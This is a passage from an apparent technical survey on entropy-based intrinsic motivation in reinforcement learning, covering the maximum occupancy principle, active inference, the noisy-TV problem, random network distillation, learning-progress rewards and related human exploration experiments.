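Recent proposals therefore try to preserve randomness only where it is useful. In a proof, for example, varying the strategy might help, but varying the digits copied from the line above would not. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) limits the entropy bonus to selected tokens and positions, and reports better results than earlier entropy-based methods. *PAEC* (2026) argues that ignoring the remaining tokens may discard useful information, and considers how to distribute the bonus over the positions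 in a response. With either approach, the designer needs some idea of where another attempt could lead to a better answer, which policy entropy alone doesn't provide.

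## The maximum occupancy principle and its comparison with active inference

A robot trained with soft actor-critic gets a bonus for varied actions but still has a task, whereas the maximum occupancy principle removes the task. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the goal of behavior is to keep moving in as many different ways as possible, and that food and safety matter only because they make more movement possible. The paper's simulated agents look for food, run from a predator and keep a four-legged robot on its feet without an external reward. The formula includes both the agent's own randomness and the randomness of the world, but in most of the published results the agent is rewarded only for its own.

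### The value of a varied future

From each state *s*, the agent tries to maximize the discounted sum of two entropies:

V(s) = average of Σ γᵗ · [α · H(A|sₜ) + β · H(S′|sₜ,aₜ)]

The first is the policy entropy at step *t*, and the second is the outcome entropy of the action the agent takes, with the next state S′ as the outcome. The weights α and β determine how much each counts, and γ is the discount. The highest possible value satisfies

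V\*(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α), where Q(s,a) = β · H(S′|s,a) + γ · Σ p(s′|s,a) · V\*(s′)

and the agent follows the softmax rule with Q(s,a) in place of expected utility. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that these equations have only one solution, and that a program can find it by starting with a guess and recalculating the values until they stop changing. Behavior depends only on the ratio of β to α. When β is zero, the equations are the causal-entropy ones from the previous section with a discount and with every reward set to zero.

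Suppose α is 1, β is 0, and the agent always has nine equally good actions. Each step then provides ln 9 = 2.20 nats, and with γ = 0.99 the whole future is worth 2.20/(1 − 0.99) = 220 nats. Now suppose one of the nine actions is fatal. Death is an absorbing state where the only action is to stay, so it yields no further entropy and has a value of zero. With eight safe actions, the future is worth 208 nats, and the softmax rule gives the fatal action a probability of about 1 in 10⁹⁰. An agent that discounts the future more heavily is less cautious. With γ = 0.5, the future is worth only 4.2 nats, and the agent takes the fatal action 1.5 percent of the time.

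Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive the entropy formula from four conditions on how much "occupancy" a step adds. The gain must depend only on the probability of the step, be larger for less probable steps, and change smoothly with the probability. The expected gain from a two-step path must also equal the sum of the expected gains from its steps. Two steps with probabilities ½ and ⅓ make a path with probability ⅙, so the gain for ⅙ must be the sum of the gains for ½ and ⅓. Only a multiple of the logarithm meets all four conditions.

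The proof relies mainly on the fourth condition, which closely resembles Shannon's grouping rule. It shows how to measure occupancy if occupancy adds up as this condition requires, but it gives no reason to seek occupancy. The word also has an unusual meaning here, because a step adds occupancy by being improbable, whether or not it leads somewhere new. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two familiar rooms therefore gains 1 bit per toss, however often it has visited both.

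### Why the list of actions matters

Some related methods reward the agent for staying close to a default policy, as Ortega and Braun's rule does for people with limited resources. The reward is then a relative entropy. If the default is to choose evenly among the n(s) actions available in state *s*, the reward for each step is

H(A|s) − ln n(s)

This is at most zero, and it equals zero whenever the agent chooses evenly among its actions, whether the agent is dead with one action or alive with nine. Every state therefore has the same value, and the agent has no reason to avoid death or to prefer places where it has more actions available. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated such an agent, it moved at random and soon died.

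A designer could repair the rule by keeping the same nine default actions in every state, including death. A dead agent can only stay, so it would then get 0 − ln 9 = −2.20 nats per step. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues accept that this version is equivalent to theirs, but they see little justification for a default policy that includes impossible actions.

Using the plain policy entropy makes the agent prefer states with many actions, so its behavior depends on which actions the designer lists. In the simulated rooms described below, an agent can't choose to walk into a wall, so it has nine actions in the middle of a room, counting diagonal moves and staying put, but only four in a corner. A step provides at most 1.39 nats of entropy in a corner, compared with 2.20 in the middle. The food is in the corners, so this difference gives the agent a reason to leave after eating. The agent behaved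 differently when the researchers gave it nine actions in every state in which it was alive.

### Agents without a task

The first test used four connected rooms, each a grid of 5 by 5 squares with food in one corner. The occupancy agent used one unit of energy per step, could store up to 100 units, and died if it ran out. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared it with a "survival agent", which earned a reward for each step it stayed alive and a tiny extra reward for eating. They also made the survival agent choose at random 45 percent of the time, a rate at which it still lived as long as the occupancy agent.

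In runs of 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent visited all four rooms, and it covered every square unless the food provided very little energy. The survival agent spent most of its time near one food source. A third agent, which always moved at random, died before it had explored much. With only 5 units of energy left, the occupancy agent moved toward food with little or no randomness. It also ate more often when it could store less energy.

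In the second test, the agent was a mouse with a small home that a cat couldn't enter. The only food was outside. The mouse often led the cat around an obstacle, which cleared the way to the food. It circled clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often, while a survival agent with the same average lifespan went clockwise up to 90 percent of the time. The mouse fled from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked capture when it was close to starving.

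The third test used a pole on a cart, and the agent died if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart reached either end of the track. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side in a way that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call dancing. The survival agent kept the pole nearly upright, where it was safest. An agent that maximized empowerment also stayed near the upright position, as in earlier tests.

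A four-legged robot has too many possible states for an exact solution, so the researchers trained one using soft actor-critic with all rewards set to zero. The robot died if its body touched the ground or rose too high. It learned to balance and walk around, and sometimes jumped or spun. The survival agent spent long periods in one place. In a version with food and the risk of starvation, the occupancy agent went directly to the food and then wandered.

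These comparisons somewhat favor the occupancy agent, because the survival agent gets no reward for variety and makes random moves as often near danger as far from it. A fairer comparison would use an agent rewarded for survival and given a bonus for policy entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested a similar agent in the four rooms, with a reward for food and an entropy bonus. When the bonus was large, this agent behaved much like the occupancy agent. The experiments are good evidence that an agent can find food and avoid danger without a reward for either, but weaker evidence that agents with rewards can't behave with as much variety.

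Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0 unless they stated otherwise, so none of the results above depend on a reward for outcome entropy. In the four rooms and on the cart, the next state is certain once the agent has acted, so its entropy is zero and β makes no difference. The cat's moves are partly random, but with β = 0 the mouse gets no bonus for them.

The derivation of the formula treats an action and the resulting state as one combined step, so it gives their entropies equal weight. The separate weights α and β are a later generalization. An agent with β = 0 in a random world, like the mouse, therefore isn't maximizing the measure that the four conditions uniquely determine.

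### When noise attracts and when it repels

β was above zero in four experiments. In one, an agent shared a grid of 5 by 5 squares with a pet that moved at random. The agent could always walk through a fence down the middle, but the pet could cross only when the fence was open. The agent could open and close it with a lever in one corner. With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time, because the agent used the lever as one more way to vary its actions. With β = 1, the agent left it open nearly all the time. The pet's next position has up to ln 9 = 2.20 nats of entropy when the fence is open, but at most ln 6 = 1.79 nats in the two columns on either side of a closed fence.

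Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, because the agent gives up some variety in its own actions and the pet gains freedom. But the agent is rewarded for the pet's noise entropy, which is a poor measure of the pet's freedom. The agent would get the same bonus from a toy that rolled around at random, and no bonus from a pet that always walked straight to its bowl, even if a closed fence kept the pet from eating.

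In the second experiment, one of the four rooms was noisy. Whatever the agent chose to do there, it moved to a random neighboring square or stayed where it was, but its choices still counted toward its policy entropy. With β = 0.3, a step in the middle of the noisy room can provide 2.20 + 0.3 × 2.20 = 2.86 nats, while a step in a quiet room provides at most 2.20.

But the agent can't reliably reach food from the noisy room. How much this matters depends on its foresight. A future with nine free choices per step would be worth 220 nats at γ = 0.99 and 22 nats at γ = 0.9. The extra 0.66 nats from the noise would then be worth a risk of death of about 0.3 percent per step at γ = 0.99 and 3 percent at γ = 0.9. In the simulations, agents spent more time in the noisy room as β increased and less as γ increased, and far-sighted agents avoided it.

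In the third experiment, each push on the right half of the cart's track failed with probability η, and when it failed the cart moved as if the agent had done nothing. An agent with β = 0 spent less time on the right as η increased, while an agent with β = 1 spent the most time there at an intermediate value of η. The entropy of whether a push works helps explain this peak, since it rises from 0.33 nats when η is 0.1 to 0.69 nats when η is 0.5, then falls to zero when η is 1 and every push fails. Agents that spent more time on the right could have much shorter lives.

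In the last of these experiments, half of the four-legged robot's arena was noisy. At each step in that half, the program randomly raised or lowered each of the 27 numbers describing the robot's posture and motion by a fixed percentage. With 1 percent noise, robots with β = 0 had no clear preference between the halves, and those with a positive β preferred the noisy one. With 5 or 7 percent noise, which could make a robot fall, robots with β at or slightly above zero avoided the noisy half, but the preference for noise still grew with β.

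The entropy bonus in the robot's noisy half is the same at 1 percent as at 7 percent, because entropy ignores how far apart the possible outcomes are; only the danger of falling changes. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues treat β as a measure of the agent's attitude to risk. They also note that a random region may represent either true noise or the agent's ignorance, and the formula rewards both equally, so the agent doesn't distinguish places where it could learn something from places where it couldn't.

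### Expected free energy

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed, does make this distinction. It represents an agent's preferences as a probability distribution P(o) over outcomes. An animal's distribution might give a high probability to a normal body temperature, for example. The agent then looks for actions with low expected free energy:

G(a) = Σ p(o|a) · ln[p(o|a)/P(o)] + average of H(O|s)

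The first term, called risk, is the relative entropy between the outcomes the agent predicts and the ones it prefers. The second, called ambiguity, is how unpredictable its observations would be even if it knew the hidden state *s* of the world.

The fair coin and the trick coin illustrate the two terms. Suppose an agent likes heads and tails equally, so P(o) is one half for each. It predicts 50:50 for a toss of either coin, so the risk is zero for both. The ambiguity is 0.69 nats for the fair coin, whose tosses stay unpredictable whatever the agent knows, and zero for the trick coin, which always lands the same way. The agent therefore tosses the trick coin. An occupancy agent with β above zero gets the same bonus for a single toss of either coin.

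Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, also gives an equivalent form of expected free energy. In the notation used here, it is

G(a) = −Σ p(o|a) · ln P(o) − [H(O|a) − H(O|S,a)]

The bracket is the information gain about the hidden state, by the fixed-action identity. Risk therefore includes a reward for outcome entropy, and ambiguity subtracts the part of it due to noise. The other term is an expected utility, with log P(o) as the utility.

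Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested agents that minimize expected free energy in the four rooms and on the cart, and found their behavior much less varied than that of agents following the maximum occupancy principle. They also proved that the best policy for minimizing expected free energy is deterministic apart from ties, because expected free energy includes no bonus for policy entropy. If nothing is random and the agent prefers all living states equally, minimizing expected free energy over an unlimited future is the same as maximizing survival.

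Kiefer objects that the agents in these experiments could see the full state of their world, so the ambiguity term had no effect. He argues that a fuller version of active inference also maximizes policy entropy. On this view, the theories differ mainly in that active inference explicitly specifies which conditions the agent must maintain.

### Two uncertain sources of food

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared the theories in a world that the agent can't fully see. Moreno-Bote is also an author of the 2024 paper. Food sources are in two opposite corners of a 5-by-5 grid. At each step, each source has a 20 percent chance of switching between full and empty. The agent can tell whether a source is full only when standing on it, and elsewhere its signal gives no information about that source. The agent tracks the probability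 that each source is full. It can store 30 units of energy, uses one per step, and gains 15 from a full source.

The occupancy agent again had β = 0. The active inference agent gave every state the same preference except starvation, which got a much lower one. It chose actions using a softmax rule with inverse temperature *d*, so a higher *d* made it more likely to pick the action with the lowest expected free energy. Both agents used γ = 0.99.

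Raising *d* made the active inference agent live longer and explore less. At *d* = 0.5, it survived 539 steps on average and typically visited 22 or 23 of the 25 squares. At *d* = 10, it survived 4,883 steps but spent 99.8 percent of its time at a single food source. An empowerment agent that looked five steps ahead also settled near one source. It couldn't take the other into account, because the two are eight moves apart.

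The occupancy agent wandered and often switched between sources when it had more than about 15 units of energy, and headed for food when it had less. The comparison is fairest at *d* = 0.8, where the two agents had similar policy entropy and lifespans.

| Measure | Maximum occupancy | Active inference, *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
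| Time spent two or more steps from the nearest source | 42% | 22% |

Two agents can therefore be equally random in their choices and still differ greatly in where they go. One reason is that the ambiguity term attracts the active inference agent to sources, even one it checked a moment ago. Standing on a source makes one of the agent's two signals reliable, which lowers ambiguity by ln 2 = 0.69 nats compared with standing anywhere else.

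An agent that valued only information would probably stay at one source too. Because the food changes so often, checking the same source again provides 0.50 nats of information per step, or 4 nats over eight steps. Walking to the other source takes eight steps and provides at most 0.69 nats on arrival.

The agents also value the future differently. The active inference agent chooses by the softmax rule, but it evaluates later states by the average expected free energy of its actions, without a bonus for being able to vary them. The occupancy agent gets this bonus, so it values energy as a means of acting freely later. The bonus also makes its life shorter than that of the most cautious active inference agents, and its trips serve no purpose beyond variety.

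The result also depends on the active inference agent's penalty for death. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave starvation a preferred probability of one in a million, which corresponds to a penalty of 13.8 nats. If this applies at every step after death, the total is 13.8/(1 − 0.99) = 1,382 nats. They used 100 instead because, although the agent lived much longer with 1,382, its behavior was nearly deterministic whenever its energy was low. A penalty of zero was worse, because at low values of *d* the agent preferred being close to starvation to being well fed. Using 100 helped the active inference agent explore but probably reduced its survival.

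Mylonas and Moreno-Bote emphasize that their occupancy agent needed no such tuning. With β = 0, it has no temperature to adjust, because α only rescales its values. But someone still has to choose the discount and which actions are available in each state, including death.

### Is death a low-entropy state?

Kiefer's most serious objection is about this last choice. In the simulations, a dead agent stays in one state forever, so death has zero entropy. In reality, a body decays and its matter disperses, which raises physical entropy. Kiefer argues that death should therefore attract an agent that seeks entropy, unless its model already separates the agent from its environment. The designer's definition of states and actions would then be keeping the agent alive, rather than the goal of maximizing entropy.

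Suppose a living agent in a world without noise gets 2.20 nats of policy entropy per step. A dead agent has no choices. Suppose, though, that its remains move at every step into one of 1,000 equally likely arrangements, which gives the next state 6.91 nats of entropy. With α = 1, death is worth 6.91β per step, so it is the better option if β is above 0.32. With β = 0, death is worth nothing and the agent avoids it.

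One can reply that the principle is about what the agent itself can do. The published version of *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* partly accepts this, adding that death may be "lower in agent-caused entropy". Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also acknowledge the role of the model, explaining that absorbing states specify what an agent should not do and that the agent works out its own goals within those limits. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote likewise describe survival in their model as a consequence of how they treat terminal states.

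This reply works for agents with β = 0, such as the mouse and the occupancy agent in the 2026 comparison. It helps the general principle less, because the four conditions that single out entropy give equal weight to actions and states. With equal weights, the decaying body in the example is worth three times as much per step as a living one. A defender could describe death more coarsely, as a single state, but then whether the agent tries to stay alive would depend on how death is described.

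Even with β = 0, whether an agent has a reason to protect itself depends on which actions its designer lists. A robot whose motors have failed can still send commands to them. If the designer lists nine commands, choosing among them at random gives the robot 2.20 nats of action entropy per step, the same as nine useless moves in the noisy room. The robot therefore has no reason to protect its motors. An agent that maximizes empowerment would have a reason, because commands that all have the same effect give it no control.

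## Agents and people drawn to random noise

An occupancy agent with β above zero is drawn to a noisy room because its formula rewards outcome entropy directly. Curious agents can end up in the same room even though their designers meant to reward learning. In the standard example, an agent that seeks whatever it can't yet predict comes across a television showing random static and keeps watching because it can never predict the static. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem and have reproduced it in simulated mazes and video games. Something similar also happens to people.

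### Rewarding prediction errors

Reinforcement learning works badly when rewards are rare. A program that earns a point only for leaving a large maze learns nothing until it first finds the exit by chance. An intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own actions, predictions or observations, gives it something to pursue in the meantime. The agent usually maximizes the external reward plus a multiple of the intrinsic one.

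Belikov credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first formal computational methods for artificial curiosity. Schmidhuber published two versions in 1991. One rewards an agent for its prediction errors, so the agent goes where its model of the world is still bad. The other rewards improvement in the predictions. Static produces large errors but no improvement, so the second version was an early remedy for the noisy-TV problem. But improvement is harder to compute, and much of the later work with large neural networks used prediction errors.

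Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this simpler kind of curiosity in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. The agent sees an image x, takes an action *a* and sees the next image x′. One network, φ, condenses each image into a shorter list of numbers, and another predicts the list for the next image. The reward is the surprise of what follows:

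r = −log p(φ(x′)|x,a)

In practice, they used the squared distance between the predicted and actual numbers, which corresponds to surprise when the prediction is a bell curve of fixed width.

The agents never saw the game score or a signal that a game had ended. One version still scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75 percent of the Atari games. The agents learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents score well because game designers give players a series of new things to find.

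### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues didn't notice any trouble with noise in these games, so they built an environment that would cause some. They started with a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent began in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. With this reward alone, it never found the goal. With curiosity added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

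They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

Two months later, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, the same group (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reported that the noisy-TV problem also arose in a game without an added TV. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a level of 24 rooms. The test version sometimes repeats the player's last action at random, which stops a program from memorizing a sequence of moves. An agent rewarded for prediction errors went back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it couldn't predict whether one more step would leave it in the same room or put it in the next one, which looks completely different. This agent averaged 400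 points, while an agent with no curiosity reward averaged 2,497.

### Why noise never stops paying

Let p be the true probabilities of an action's outcomes and q the probabilities that the agent's model gives them. The average surprise is then

Σ p(o|a) · log₂[1/q(o|a)] = H(O|a) + Σ p(o|a) · log₂[p(o|a)/q(o|a)]

The first term, calculated with the true probabilities, is the noise entropy, which learning cannot reduce. The last term is the relative entropy between the truth and the model, which shrinks to zero as the model improves. Average surprise therefore starts high for anything unfamiliar but falls only as far as the noise entropy, which is zero for something learnable that has no noise.

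Suppose an agent is rewarded for surprise. It looks into a new room that could have any of eight equally likely layouts, then watches a television that shows one of eight pictures at random. The first look at either gives an average of 3 bits of surprise. Looking at the room again gives none, but every later look at the television gives another 3 bits on average. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, watching forever gives a total of 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300 bits. Even without discounting, the agent would have to discover 100 new rooms to get as much, and it would get nothing while walking between them.

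When the reward is squared prediction error, its average cannot fall below the variance of the noise. If a pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. If the pixel flickers between 0.50 and 0.52 instead, it still has 1 bit of entropy, but the squared error is only 0.0001. Turning down the television's contrast would therefore make it much less attractive to most of these agents.

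The trap doesn't require true randomness. A screen that shows the digits of pi has no noise entropy, but a small network will probably never learn to predict them. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, an overly simple model or an incomplete view of the world can cause the same problem as noise.

### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* addresses this problem by having the agent predict a fixed function of the image it has just received, instead of predicting which image will come next. A target network, whose weights are set randomly and never changed, turns each image into an arbitrary list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce these lists from the images the agent has seen, and its squared error is the intrinsic reward. Each image has exactly one right answer, so there is no noise entropy to keep the error high. The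 error is large for unfamiliar images and small for familiar ones, so it measures novelty.

This agent averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for the average human player. The best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, but it couldn't plan far ahead. The level has four keys and six doors, and the final room is behind two of the doors, so a player has to save keys by leaving some nearer doors shut, which the agent rarely did. After collecting all the points it could reliably get, it often did dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a rolling skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stayed interesting because they were rare in its experience.

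Noise can also earn a novelty bonus. Some older methods give a bonus of 1/√n for a state the agent has visited *n* times. If a television shows one of eight pictures at random, an agent that has watched 800 times has seen each picture about 100 times, so the bonus has fallen to 0.1. But a screen of static with only 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible pictures, so practically every picture is new and the bonus stays at 1. Random network distillation can improve on this only if its second network learns to treat one screen of static like another.

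*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested the effect of adding a noisy TV to a grid of rooms. The success rate fell by about 11 percent for a novelty-seeking agent using random network distillation, and by about 8 percent for an agent trained with SGCRL to reach a specified goal. The agents differed much more in where they went. The novelty-seeking agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the TV. It also visited 91 percent of the 371 possible states, while the SGCRL agent visited 36 percent. Many of those states differed only in what was on the screen, so visiting more of them doesn't necessarily mean the agent explored better.

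### Disagreement and information gain

Another remedy is to train several models and reward the agent where their predictions differ. The predictions differ in places where the models have had little training data. After enough training on static, the models all predict the same average gray, and the reward disappears. For the pixel that is black or white at random, suppose each model has learned the average from its own 100 examples. The variance among their predictions is then about 0.25/100 = 0.0025, while the squared prediction error is still slightly above 0.25. BALD applies the same idea to requests for labels instead of an agent's movements, and both methods can miss a mistake that all the models share. Training several models also takes more computation than training one.

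The most direct solution is to reward information gain. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the world, and its reward is the relative entropy between its beliefs after and before an observation. The average of this reward is Lindley's measure. For the coin of unknown bias, this average falls from 0.28 bits on the first toss to 0.03 after 10 heads and 10 tails, and to 0.007 after 50 of each. Over 1,000 tosses, the agent can expect to gain about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, while a fair coin produces 1,000 bits of surprise.

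Information gain is hard to compute. Hou, An and Du (2025) note in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that it requires a full distribution over models, which takes a lot of computation to maintain when the observations are images. Even an agent that calculated information gain exactly could get stuck watching a different kind of television. If a channel broadcast an endless quiz on the populations of small towns, every question would have a learnable answer, so an agent that seeks information for its own sake could watch it for years.

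### Learning progress

Hou and colleagues return to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement. Their agent has one network that predicts the next observation and another that predicts how large the error of the first network's previous version would have been. The reward is

r = predicted log error of the old model − log error of the current model

If the error in a learnable place falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the reward is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. In front of the television, the error is about 0.25 before and after training, so the reward averages zero. The agent uses the second network because comparing the two versions on a single observation is unreliable and can give a negative result even when the agent has learned something.

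Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, this reward is zero only when the information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. This doesn't ensure that the two measures rank actions in the same order.

They compared seven methods on a simulated car in a valley, with no reward for reaching the top, and counted how many of 100 combinations of position and speed the car visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the agent's observations with random numbers. The table shows five of the methods. The first predicts only features that help to identify the agent's own actions, and the second subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error.

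| Intrinsic reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

Learning progress lost the least to noise, but its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is well within the variation among the five runs. Without noise, disagreement was clearly better. The agent switched on the noise itself in this test, so the first method's collapse makes sense if its features kept whatever the agent's controls could change.

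In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, an agent rewarded for learning progress visited the most places when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing still brought up random photographs (1,340). Without noise, an agent rewarded for distance from places it had already visited did best, with 1,276. Adding the same kind of photographs to Atari games lowered the learning-progress agent's score by 3.9 percent in Space Invaders and 4.7 percent in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3 percent in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that scored highest in Space Invaders without the photographs lost its entire score when they were added. These results are good evidence that current methods can resist noise, though methods that do so may explore somewhat less when there is no noise.

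An agent rewarded for learning progress can also be drawn away from something it needs to relearn. If someone changes the locks in a building, the agent's prediction error might jump from 0.1 to 0.6, which counts as progress of −0.5. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) propose rewarding the size of the change in either direction. They cite an experiment in which people's exploratory responses rose from 5 to 40 percent within a few trials after the task changed, then slowly returned to 5 percent.

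But taking absolute values brings back some of the original problem. Suppose an agent guesses the results of coin tosses and compares its success rate over the last 20 guesses with its rate over the 20 before. The signed change averages zero, but the absolute change averages about 13 percentage points from luck alone. Comparing blocks of 500 guesses reduces this to about 2.5 points, but the agent then notices real changes much later.

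### People in a random region

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, tested many researchers' assumption that people aren't drawn to noisy TVs. The 57 participants explored a network of pictures by clicking on one of three disks under each picture. Six pictures formed a path to a goal, and wrong choices led to two trap pictures. One disk under the fourth picture on the path led to a region of 50 more pictures. Under each of these, two disks led to another of the 50 at random, and the third always led back to the path.

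The participants had to find a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers made the chance of reaching two of them practically zero. Each person therefore kept finding the same goal. People had good reason to search for a better goal if they had found the 2-franc one, but not if they had found the 4-franc one.

During the first search, people learned to avoid the traps, and the share of their time spent in the random region rose by about 14 percentage points from the first half to the second. In later searches, people with less valuable goals spent a larger share of their time there (the correlation between goal value and share of time was about −0.5). The 2-franc group's searches didn't get shorter over the last four rounds. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random region, though they had nothing to gain.

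Most participants knew the path. When the researchers asked participants afterward to draw the connections between pictures, at least 75 percent drew each link on the path correctly, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path.

Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four learning models to the choices. The models were identical except for the intrinsic reward:

- Novelty: −log p(s), where p(s) is how often the person has seen picture s, as a share of all pictures seen
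- Surprise: −log p(s′|s,a), where p is the person's estimate of the probability that disk *a* leads from s to s′
- Information gain: the relative entropy between the estimated probabilities before and after a click
- No intrinsic reward, only initial optimism about untried actions

The novelty model fitted most participants' choices best in each of the three groups, and the information gain model came second. By the fifth search, the novelty model correctly predicted over 60 percent of clicks by people whose data were not used to fit it, compared with 33 percent by chance.

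Under these formulas, the random region can hold a novelty seeker's interest because each of its many pictures appears rarely. Suppose someone spends half the time there and divides the other half equally among the eight remaining pictures. Each random picture then makes up 1 percent of what the person sees and has a novelty of 6.6 bits, while each of the others makes up 6.25 percent and has a novelty of 4 bits. These numbers stay the same however long the person continues. The person would have to spend 86 percent of the time in the random region to make all 58 pictures equally familiar. Surprise also stays at 5.6 bits per random click, but information gain fades as the person learns that every picture there is equally likely.

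The evidence for distraction is strongest in the 4-franc group, because people in the other groups might still have been looking for a better goal and could reasonably search the largest part of the network. The model has 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues present it as a summary of the data that may not match how people think. They compare the random region to endless scrolling on social media, where each swipe brings something new but the user knows of better things to do.

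### What people want to know

People seem to explore differently when their goal is to learn. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people guessed which of two foods cartoon monsters liked. Three of the four monster families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and in the fourth the food was random. After 15 practice guesses on each family, participants made 250 more on whichever families they chose.

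Roughly half of the participants were told that a test would follow and that they should learn as much as possible. They spent 36.9 percent of their 250 guesses, or about 92, on the random family. The others could do as they liked. They preferred the easiest family and spent 23.4 percent of their guesses on the random one, close to the 25 percent expected by chance. Those trying hardest to learn perhaps spent more time on noise because they mistook it for a difficult rule. Some of this may have been sensible, since a person who has mastered the other three families has nothing else left to try.

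Ten and colleagues found that models with a learning-progress term fitted people's choices best, a result that Hou and colleagues cite as inspiration for their method. This finding supports the idea that people monitor their own progress, but given the 36.9 percent figure, such monitoring doesn't reliably keep them away from noise. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* also found that people stayed longer with an activity when they were making more progress, and that both expected progress and novelty affected what they chose next.

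These studies probably disagree partly because their tasks differ. *Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier experiment in which people searched for a hidden reward, also found that novelty explained their choices better than surprise or uncertainty. It suggests that seeking uncertainty might make more sense if people had to draw an accurate map.

In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy, 2026), 194 participants explored four tables in each round, with two decks of cards on each table. They tried to learn which deck on each table had more cards of a certain color. They earned nothing while exploring and 25 cents for each correct answer in a test at the end. Their uncertainty about the answer for each table was a better predictor of which table they chose than either the expected information gain from the next card or the number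 of cards they had already seen there.

This is uncertainty about a fact they could learn, so it differs from the entropy of the next card. Cards are least predictable when both decks are half orange and half blue, but a person who already knows which of two similar decks is more orange has no uncertainty left to resolve.

When participants knew almost nothing about either table on offer (a total uncertainty above 1.28 nats, out of a possible 1.39), they instead preferred the table they knew slightly better. This happened on about a fifth of trials. These choices were faster, and Abir and colleagues found no sign that the strategy impaired learning. They interpret it as a way to save mental effort. An artificial agent with an unlimited reward for surprise has no such reason to avoid uncertainty.

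### Avoiding surprise

An agent can also treat surprise as a cost. Glen Berseth and colleagues proposed this in *SMiRL* (2019), whose name stands for surprise-minimizing reinforcement learning. The agent estimates how often it has been in each kind of state and earns

r(s) = log p(s)

This reward is the negative of the novelty reward from the picture experiment. An agent that has spent half its time in a quiet room loses 1 bit for each further step there, but 6.6 bits for seeing a television picture that makes up 1 percent of its experience. In the long run, its average reward approaches minus the entropy of the states it visits, so it avoids noise.

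Seeking familiar states is useful when the environment keeps disrupting them. In Tetris, random pieces keep falling, and the board becomes less familiar as they pile up, so the player has to clear rows to keep it familiar. Berseth and colleagues' agents learned to play Tetris and the shooting game Doom, and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling, without any reward for those tasks.

In a calm world, the same agent has no reason to do anything. It can stay in an empty, dark room, where p(s) approaches 1 and surprise approaches zero. Philosophers and neuroscientists call this the dark-room problem, an old objection to theories that explain behavior as the avoidance of surprise. Karl Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that an animal that expects to eat and move around would find a lifetime in a dark room very surprising. This reply works if "expects" refers to a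 fixed distribution of preferred states, as in active inference. But then the preferences keep the animal out of the room, and someone still has to specify them. Berseth and colleagues' agent learns its expectations from experience, so the longer it stays in the room, the less surprising the room becomes.

Later methods combine seeking and avoiding surprise. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021), Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues have two policies take turns controlling the same agent. One is trained to get the agent into surprising situations and the other to restore order. The second policy can't just keep the agent in a dark room, because the first will keep moving it out.

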